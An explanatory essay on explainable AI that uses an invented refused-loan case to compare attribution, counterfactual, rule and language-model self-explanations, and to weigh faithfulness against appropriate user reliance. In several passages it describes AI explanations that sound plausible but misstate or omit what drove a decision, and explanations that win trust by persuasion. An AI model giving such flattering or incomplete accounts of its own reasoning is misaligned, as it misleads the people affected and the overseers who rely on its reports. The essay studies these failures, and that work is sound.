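# What makes an AI explanation trustworthy: faithfulness, user reliance and correction

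## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and who needs it

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. The output may be a refused loan, a recommended treatment or a job applicant's place in a ranking, and the account may come from the system itself, from separate software or from a person. Researchers call the field that develops such accounts explainable AI, or XAI. The name is fairly recent, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component.

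A short decision tree or a formula with five weights needs little explaining, because anyone with patience can follow it from the input to the result. Lenders, however, mostly get better predictions from models that nobody can follow this way, such as large collections of decision trees. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, report that the gain is big enough to make lenders unwilling to return to simpler models. Lenders therefore usually keep the complex model and have a second algorithm explain its outputs afterwards. Because the score and the explanation come from separate algorithms, either can be wrong while the other is right.

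### A refused loan

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system estimates her chance of repaying it at 0.46. The bank lends only at 0.50 or above, so the loan officer follows the system and refuses. Ana and the officer both receive an explanation with only one reason, that her income is too low.

Two things have gone wrong, and neither is visible in that sentence. The bank's file puts Ana's income at 24,000 euros a year, but she earns 34,000. The model also lowers her score because of her postcode, and the explanation omits this.

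| Ana's case | Estimated chance of repayment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the bank recorded it | 0.46 | Refused |
| With the income corrected, nothing else changed | 0.51 | Granted |
| With the postcode penalty removed, nothing else changed | 0.52 | Granted |
| With both changes | 0.57 | Granted |

Assume for simplicity that the score behaves like a weighted sum in which every 1,000 euros of recorded income adds 0.005 and a penalised postcode subtracts 0.06. The reason Ana received is then true but incomplete, because her recorded income did lower her score but was not the only factor. The income record is also false, and the model contains a penalty that she might well object to. These faults in the explanation, the data and the model are separate, and fixing one does not fix the others.

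### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum only has to match the model for similar cases, so the weights may be quite different for another applicant.

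*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output when none of the applicant's details are known. It then adds the details one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages these changes over all possible orders. The base value and the resulting numbers always add up to the actual output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. If the model is a weighted sum and the inputs are independent, each number is the input's weight multiplied by the input's difference from its average.

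Suppose that applicants to Ana's bank score 0.56 on average and earn 40,000 euros, and that one in six lives in a penalised postcode. Her income then contributes 0.005 × (24 − 40) = −0.08, and her postcode −0.06 × (1 − 1/6) = −0.05. If her long time in the same job contributes +0.03, her attribution reads:

> Base value 0.56; income −0.08; postcode −0.05; years in current job +0.03; result 0.46.

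Ana's postcode has a SHAP value of −0.05, although removing the penalty would raise her score by 0.06. The numbers differ because SHAP compares Ana with the average applicant, whose score already includes a sixth of the penalty. The gap is small here, but readers can easily mistake an attribution for a list of how the score would change if each input were removed.

A counterfactual explanation answers that kind of question directly. It is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, and software produces it by searching for a small change to the input that tips the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people who face automated decisions, partly because it requires no account of the model's internal workings. For Ana it could be:

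> With a recorded income of 32,000 euros instead of 24,000, you would have received the loan.

The extra 8,000 euros add 0.04, just enough to reach the threshold. The lender could just as truthfully tell her that she would have received the loan at an address without the penalty. Most refusals allow several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving a varied set, because the person cannot always make the smallest change. But whoever chooses the set can leave some out. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman to raise her income, stay longer in her job and borrow less, but deliberately withholds the counterfactual in which she is a man and gets the loan.

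A rule explanation gives conditions under which the model would have produced the same output almost whatever else was true of the case. The standard example is the Anchor, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. Their algorithm begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it tests the candidates on sampled cases and keeps the one under which the model's answer changes least often, until the answer holds in a set share of cases, 95% in their experiments. On data from the lending website Lending Club, one such rule was that a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". Ana's could be:

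> If recorded income is at most 25,000 euros and the postcode is a penalised one, then refuse.

Income alone would be a poor Anchor in Ana's case, because an applicant with her recorded income and job history who lives elsewhere scores 0.52 and gets the money.

The fourth kind, the self-explanation, is an account in words that a language model gives of its own output. The model produces it in the same way as it produces any other text, when someone asks for reasons. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three small language models the details of loan applications and asked each for an estimated probability of full repayment together with a brief explanation. If Ana's bank used a language model in that way, she might get the sentence she did get:

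> Estimated chance of repayment: 0.46. The applicant's income is too low.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also count chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, as a self-explanation. They note that the ordinary language of such texts creates a strong impression of transparency. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing its readers find it, and a highly plausible explanation can still be inaccurate. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treated the models' reasons as unverified claims and compared them with SHAP values.

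Some systems combine these kinds of explanation. Pratama and Tseng observe that neither loan officers nor applicants read rows of signed decimals, and they built a system of a commonly proposed type to address this. One set of models scores the applicant, SHAP and LIME attribute the score to different factors, and a small language model describes the leading factors in two or three sentences. The result looks like a self-explanation but isn't one, because the language model had no part in the scoring. It works from a summary of another model's behaviour, which Pratama and Tseng call "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it".

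In Ana's case, the attribution and the Anchor reveal the postcode, while the counterfactual about income and the self-explanation omit it. This doesn't make attributions and Anchors inherently more honest, because a bank that computed the full attribution but showed Ana only the largest number would also be telling her only about her income.

### Three kinds of reader

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, begin their advice to designers with the question of who an explanation is for. They distinguish developers, operators such as bankers and doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. Developers and auditors can be grouped together for most purposes, because both examine the model and not just one case. The other two groups are users, who make decisions with the help of the system's advice, and decision subjects, the people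 those decisions are about. Much writing on AI calls all of these people users. The difference matters in the loan case, because the officer can see the system's advice and overrule it, while Ana can do neither.

A developer or auditor wants to find faults. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, lists data quality and model structure as things a developer may inspect. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A model can exploit that correlation and perform extremely well in testing. The mistake is hard to see in the predictions alone, but it is obvious once an attribution ranks "patient ID" near the top. At Ana's bank, an auditor would care less about her −0.05 than about how many refusals depend on the postcode and what the postcode is a proxy for.

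The loan officer only has to decide whether to follow the advice on this file. Users like the officer usually know their field but not how the AI works, and they can compare an explanation with other evidence. Seeing the recorded income next to Ana's payslip would probably help the officer most. A user's needs also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when new to it, and later, with a patient to treat, wants the reasoning behind that patient's score.

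Ana, the decision subject, may want any of the three things that Wachter and colleagues list: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, or to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Contesting the refusal she has already had (contestability) is different from changing her circumstances for a future application (recourse), and an explanation can help with one but be useless for the other. For example, advice to earn 8,000 euros more doesn't help an applicant whose income the bank has underestimated by 10,000 euros.

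Ana may also be asking why she is not creditworthy, which no explanation of the model can answer. Martens and colleagues separate that question from why the system denied someone credit. A model can predict default well from inputs that correlate with it but don't cause it. The system denied Ana credit because of her recorded income and her postcode, but she may in fact be creditworthy, in which case there is no answer to why she isn't.

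One explanation will therefore rarely suit everybody. Dhar and colleagues recommend attributions mainly for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for users, auditors and decision subjects. These groups' interests also conflict. A counterfactual that tells Ana exactly what income would have been enough also reveals something about the bank's threshold, which the bank may regard as a trade secret. In practice, the developer's needs have tended to come first. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* describes explanation algorithms as often designed with no particular use in mind, or mainly to help developers and researchers inspect models. To find out what people want to know, it used interviews with 20 designers, covering 16 applications of machine learning, which yielded more than 50 questions in nine categories.

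### Trusting the system and trusting the explanation

Developers often offer explanations to build trust, but the word "trust" is used in several ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. A loan officer who doubts a scoring system may still rely on it if she has forty files to clear by Friday. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on how people feel about it or use it. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) instead treats trust as closer to reliance with little or no monitoring,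 so an officer who checks every file does not fully trust the system, even if she speaks well of it. The paper also adopts the idea of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. An officer who is confident in a system because its explanation is well written does not have warranted trust, even if the system happens to be good.

In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a single prediction from trusting a model in general. Trusting an explanation is a separate matter, and one of their experiments shows that it can be a good reason to distrust the model. They trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come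 from the messages' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

However, people need separate reasons to believe the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in how LIME calculates its weights, including its use of a sample of altered copies. SHAP is also usually an approximation, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant and model can pick out different inputs as important. The loan officer in Ana's case might have good reason to trust a scoring system with a long and accurate record but very little reason to trust the one line of text that came with her score.

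People apply three different standards when judging whether an explanation deserves trust. Some ask whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the decision. Some ask whether it leads people to rely on the system when the system is right and not when it is wrong. Others ask whether the reasons it gives are morally acceptable ones for deciding about a person. A further question is whether Ana, who received an incomplete explanation, or the officer, who acted on it, can still challenge the refusal and have it corrected.

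## The view that an explanation must report how the model decided

On this view, Ana's explanation deserves trust only as far as it reports what produced her refusal. Researchers call this faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to readers, and either can occur without the other. They give the example of a program trained to imitate explanations written by people. Its explanations will tend to sound reasonable but may not match how the model decided.

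Readers' opinions of an explanation are evidence only of its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's beliefs about the model have legal consequences.

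Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers had often rejected an explanation method after finding a single case where it went wrong. They call this unproductive, because any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. They prefer to ask for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful. A bank might find, for example, that its attributions are accurate for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed.

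### The argument for faithfulness

The case for this standard has three premises:

1. People use an explanation to predict what the model will do in other cases and to check whether it works as it should.
2. An unfaithful explanation gives them false beliefs about the model.
3. Trust that rests on false beliefs about the model is unwarranted, even when the decision is right.

If all three hold, people should trust an explanation only as far as it is faithful.

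People use explanations to predict what a model will do and to check how it decided. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions clinicians who want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and developers looking for the input that caused an error. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes prediction part of the definition, so that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing what the model will do with similar cases. At Ana's bank, the loan officer might use the explanation to guess how the system will treat the next applicant. The argument doesn't apply to an officer who never reads explanations and so places no trust in them.

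The premise about false beliefs needs qualifying, because Ana's explanation is incomplete but not false. Suppose the next applicant's file matches hers except for an address without the postcode penalty. An officer who thinks income alone caused Ana's refusal will expect another refusal, but this applicant scores 0.52 and gets the loan. An officer who knew that the bank reports only the largest factor wouldn't make this mistake. An incomplete explanation therefore misleads people who believe it is complete, and nothing in the sentence Ana received indicates that it leaves factors out.

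Trust can be unwarranted even when the decision is right. Suppose another applicant, Ben, has a file that contains the same information as Ana's, but his is accurate. He would have defaulted, so the bank is right to refuse him. The officer reads that his income was too low and concludes that the system identifies bad risks by their income. But Ben, too, would have scored 0.52 without the postcode penalty, so the system would lend to someone with the same income and the same poor prospects in another part of town. An officer who trusted the system because of the explanation of Ben's refusal would approve that loan.

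She might still have good reason to trust the system, such as years of accurate predictions. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish evidence that a model is reliable from evidence that an explanation is faithful. People establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows that the model works the way the world does. A faithful report that Ana's postcode lowered her score wouldn't show that living there makes people default. A faithful report that the model used an income of 24,000 euros wouldn't reveal that the figure is wrong, because the model did use it.

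Faithfulness is therefore not enough to make a system worth trusting. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) quotes two conditions under which explanations could lead to trustworthy AI: the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must agree with what the user already considers reasonable. An officer who learned about the postcode penalty might well trust the system less, which defenders of faithfulness would count as a success.

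### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds explanations to the same standard and concludes that organisations should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, an organisation could use the simpler model instead. But if the two models agree only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

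An explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may still be wrong about how the model reached them. US courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. The explanation "You will be arrested because you are black" could then match COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS didn't use race.

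Rudin recommends interpretable models, which developers restrict in form so that people can follow them. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Mistakes like the one in Ana's file are also more likely in long questionnaires. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

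How much this would change lending depends on how often such alternatives exist. Pratama and Tseng reported that lenders are unwilling to give up complex models because they predict well. Rudin answers that for data in neat columns, such as loan files, the difference in accuracy between complex and interpretable models is often negligible. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well and one won a prize. Rudin suspects that this is common, because when many models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Ana's bank would have no excuse for keeping its calculation from her, because its score behaves like a weighted sum that it could show her.

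Rudin's dilemma applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. The counterfactual that Ana would have received the loan with a recorded income of 32,000 euros is exactly true, but the bank couldn't use it in place of the model to decide other applications. Rudin separately objects to counterfactuals because the lender doesn't know which of several possible changes would be easiest for the applicant.

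Interpretable models need checking too, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn, "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers used to call attention, the weights that many language models give to different words, inherently interpretable, until later studies cast doubt on whether those weights explain the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies Rudin's approach to language models and uses a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of changes, such as masking a word, and only if the model's training prepared it for those changes.

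### When an approximation is good enough

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that LIME's weighted sum works quite differently from the model it explains and sometimes disagrees with it. He argues that it can still provide significant understanding. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they never interacted, but it helps students understand how pressure relates to volume. LIME similarly treats minor influences as zero, which helps people see the major ones. Some critics go further than Rudin. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports their view that any match between such an explanation and the model's reasoning is "merely a matter of chance". That is too strong for LIME, which fits its sum to the model's outputs.

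Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false simplification can be useful, but asks what it leaves out and for what purpose. Ignoring how gas molecules interact is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, because the interactions make almost no difference there. She contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The simplification put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and was later dropped.

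Sullivan considers a test that removes everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. Ana's explanation fails because it mentions only income, yet she would get the loan without the postcode penalty. Like the Dutch model, it puts all the blame on one factor. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations, partly because their readers know less about where they stop working than physicists know about the limits of the gas law. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations only in science, and only if people acknowledge their limits and test them. Unlike a loan applicant, a researcher can follow up a doubtful explanation with an experiment.

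The reply to Rudin therefore works only where someone has checked that the omissions don't matter for the explanation's purpose. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and Fleisher also keeps faithfulness as a standard. He writes that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, that must be what drove the decision.

### Whether the concept fits language models

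A different objection is that faithfulness itself rests on assumptions that don't hold. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three behind the existing tests, without endorsing them:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that explains near-identical cases differently is then unfaithful.
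- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Researchers can then test an attribution by deleting the parts it ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes.

Rudin's example of race and criminal history casts doubt on the model assumption, because two models can agree while using different inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fit language models poorly. The same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Removing a comma can change the answer, so inputs that look alike to people may not be alike for the model. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling, apparently by drawing on what they learned in training.

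These are serious problems for the tests, but they don't show that explanations have nothing to be faithful to. If a language model refused Ana because of her income on one run and because of her postcode on another, two different explanations could both be faithful, each to its own run. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend that evaluators allow for this variation. They also accept that if deleting the words an explanation cites doesn't change the model's output, this is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

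Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open, including what an explanation claims about the model. "The applicant's income is too low" could mean that income lowered Ana's score more than anything else did, which her SHAP values support (−0.08 for income and −0.05 for the postcode). It could also mean that nothing else counted against her, which is false because her postcode did. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether the sentence is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues would resolve the disagreement by considering the explanation's purpose.

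The definition from Mayne and colleagues avoids the three assumptions. It requires only that people, or other models, predict a model's behaviour better with its explanation than without it, and for the 18 language models they studied, other models did. But helping with prediction is a weaker requirement than reporting what drove the decision. An explanation that cited race could help someone predict COMPAS scores wherever race and criminal history are correlated, even if COMPAS ignored race. It would fail only on pairs of defendants who differed in race and nothing else, so the result depends heavily on which cases the evaluator picks.

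### Whether usefulness should replace faithfulness

A faithful explanation can also be useless to the person who receives it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes a choice between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues respond, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that people should judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument to weigh rather than a report of the model's reasoning. For example, a medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Language models could also put technical attributions into plain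 words, with a check for distortions.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how much faithfulness matters. Its main text calls actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Its conclusion, however, recommends no longer treating faithfulness as a primary objective. A defender of faithfulness can accept the main text and reject the conclusion. Ana could act on "the applicant's income is too low", perhaps by spending two years working towards a promotion. But she might have done better to challenge the postcode penalty, and she can't know that unless someone tells her the penalty affected the decision.

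The idea of treating self-explanations as arguments is harder to answer. If the officer reads the sentence as an argument that Ana is a bad risk, she can check it against Ana's payslip without knowing how the system arrived at 0.46. The defender can grant this, because the sentence is then evidence about Ana, not an account of the model. It gives the officer no grounds for predicting what the system will do with the next file.

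Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the highlighting never shows what drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. Someone who cares mainly about those decisions could instead conclude that the users never needed faithfulness.

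## The view that an explanation must help people rely on AI correctly

This view treats an explanation as a tool for making decisions. By this standard, the random highlighting that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined is a good explanation, because people who see it accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If Ana's bank gave its loan officers a completely faithful explanation of every score and they kept making the same mistakes, the explanation would have failed.

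Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue for this view in detail in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They object that researchers often test explanations for properties such as faithfulness, or ask readers whether they understand the explanations, without checking whether decisions improve. They cite an analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

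They also prove that a perfect decision-maker would have no use for explanations. Software computes an explanation from the applicant's details and the model's prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the applicant. An officer who had both, and knew exactly how they relate to repayment, would decide just as well without it. Real officers can't extract everything from a long file, and an explanation helps them only as far as it makes up for this. To find out whether it does, someone has to give officers the explanation and look at their decisions, because comparing the explanation with the model won't show this.

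### More reliance, appropriate reliance and better decisions

An explanation can make people follow the AI more often, make them follow it in the right cases, or make more of their final decisions correct. Earlier research on advice often measured how much of it people followed, using terms such as acceptance, compliance and utilisation. Hardly anyone now defends this as a goal, for reasons that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Much of the older work assumed perfect advice, but real systems make mistakes, and a doctor who would have found a cancer alone may miss it after wrong advice. Some advisers also benefited from acceptance itself, such as financial advisers whose bonuses depended on sales, but an organisation that builds a system for its own staff wants them to reject bad advice. In addition, people who always follow the AI can never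 do better than the AI.

Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when it is right, and they follow it only then. The system raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. They rely on it equally well, so the remaining difference comes from their own skill.

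### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and is right in 80. Because each case has only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
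| AI errors caught, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| **Accuracy:** share of final decisions that are right | 80% | 82% |
| **Agreement rate:** share of all advice followed | 76% | 90% |
| **Overreliance:** share of wrong advice followed | 40% | 70% |
| **Underreliance:** share of right advice rejected | 15% | 5% |

With the explanation, accuracy rises, but users catch half as many of the AI's errors and are worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice shrinks from 45 percentage points (85% against 40%) to 25 (95% against 70%). The gain in accuracy comes from accepting 14 more answers, of which 8 are right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more advice. Following more advice also lowers the number of decisions users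 could at best get right, from 96 when they reject 24 answers to 90 when they reject only 10.

Agreement can also be a coincidence. An officer who had already decided to refuse Ana isn't relying on the system when it recommends a refusal. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the advice and let them decide again. They use two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
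- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

Suppose users in the example are initially wrong in 20 of the 80 cases that the AI gets right, and initially right in 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that they change their minds only when the AI disagrees with them. Without the explanation, they switch to the AI's correct answer in 8 of 20 cases and keep their own correct answer in 12 of 15, so relative AI reliance is 40% and relative self-reliance is 80%. With the explanation, they switch in 16 of 20 and keep their answer in 6 of 15, so relative AI reliance rises to 80% and relative self-reliance falls to 40%.

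Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people with the AI do better than either would alone. These users would get 75 decisions right alone, and the AI gets 80. With the AI but no explanation, they also get 80, so their reliance is not appropriate. With the explanation they get 82, so it is, even though overreliance has risen from 40% to 70%. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this explanation if one measured accuracy and the other overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, 13 overreliance and 10 relative AI reliance.

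### What each error costs

The measures so far don't account for how much harm each error does. If following wrong advice does harm *w* and rejecting right advice does harm *r*, the total harm is 8*w* + 12*r* without the explanation and 14*w* + 4*r* with it. The explanation reduces the total only if 6*w* is less than 8*r*, so following wrong advice must do less than 4/3 as much harm as rejecting right advice.

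Suppose the wrong advice is always to lend to someone who will default, and following it loses the bank 10,000 euros each time. Suppose the right advice that officers reject is always to lend to someone who would repay, and rejecting it loses the bank 1,000 euros in interest each time. The errors then cost the bank 92,000 euros without the explanation and 144,000 euros with it, so the explanation costs the bank 52,000 euros even though it raises accuracy.

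Guo, Ustun and Hullman account for the consequences of decisions by giving every combination of action and outcome a score. In one of their examples, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy, and a fixed score between 0 and 1 for not doing a biopsy. The best policy is to do the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds that fixed score. They measure an explanation's value by how much it raises the average score.

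The usual definition of appropriate reliance can also count a reasonable decision as inappropriate because of bad luck. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice, to lend. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under this definition following the advice was appropriate only in the first case, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They recommend judging the person's strategy rather than the outcome, and say people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

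In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly define the right level of reliance as that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. In the 100 cases, users and AI initially disagree 35 times, and the AI is right in 20 of these. A user who can't tell the 20 from the other 15 would do best to follow the AI every time, yet the usual measure would give that user an overreliance of 100%. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Information about the AI's accuracy might reduce the first loss, while a better explanation or more careful reading might be needed to reduce the second.

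### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. The AI says there is a way through, and a user who doubts it must solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the user can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many mathematical puzzles also take a long time to find but little time to check.

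Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task alone and the risk of accepting the AI's answer unchecked. Suppose a maze takes ten minutes to solve, the AI's suggested path takes one minute to trace, and the AI is right four times out of five. A user who checks every path, and solves the maze only when the path fails, needs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. But if checking also takes ten minutes, the average rises to 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 minutes, and the user would do better to ignore the AI. Many people will instead accept its answer unchecked. In the researchers' first maze experiment, highlighted paths reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes.

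An explanation doesn't need to be a complete proof, because a path with a tenth missing would still save most of the work. But it must fit the question. Fok and Weld expect one path to be of little help in finding the nearest of three exits, since the user would also need the shortest paths to the other two. The same kind of explanation can work for one task and not for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review can't confirm whether the review is positive, because the rest of the text may outweigh them.

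Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and judge that the explanations allowed verification in only five. In those five, people with explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They also did so in three other tasks, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The match between verification and better performance is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known. They count loan decisions among the tasks that may have no verifiable answer. Nobody can check today whether Ana will repay, but the officer can quickly check her recorded income against a payslip if the explanation gives the figure.

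On this account, faithfulness is secondary. If a separate program had drawn the path through the maze, the path would not show how the AI found its answer, but it would prove the answer just as well. The full list of weights in a large formula is faithful but far too long to check. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decision-making, though they later limit the claim to a single isolated decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, and that explanations may be better suited to debugging and auditing than to individual decisions. That is a large concession, because loan officers use the same system for hundreds of decisions, and an officer who knew about the postcode penalty could watch for it in every file.

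### Whether the standard rewards persuasion

If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people trust it more can improve their decisions, even a well-written explanation that contains no information. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible-sounding explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. An improvement that comes from persuasion lasts only as long as the AI stays accurate. If users in the 100-case example keep following right and wrong advice at the same rates, the explanation lowers accuracy once the AI is right in fewer than 75 cases. If it is right in 60, users would make 75 correct decisions without the explanation and 69 with it.

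A better reply is to use a measure that persuasion alone can't raise. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average, across the four groups, of the share of answers readers judge correctly with the explanation. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is. If the explanation in the 100-case example only moved users towards acceptance, it would score (1 + 8/12 + 6/12 + 0) / 4 = 0.54, barely more than accepting everything would. Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models, using other models as readers after checking them against 19 students. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly on their wrong answers.

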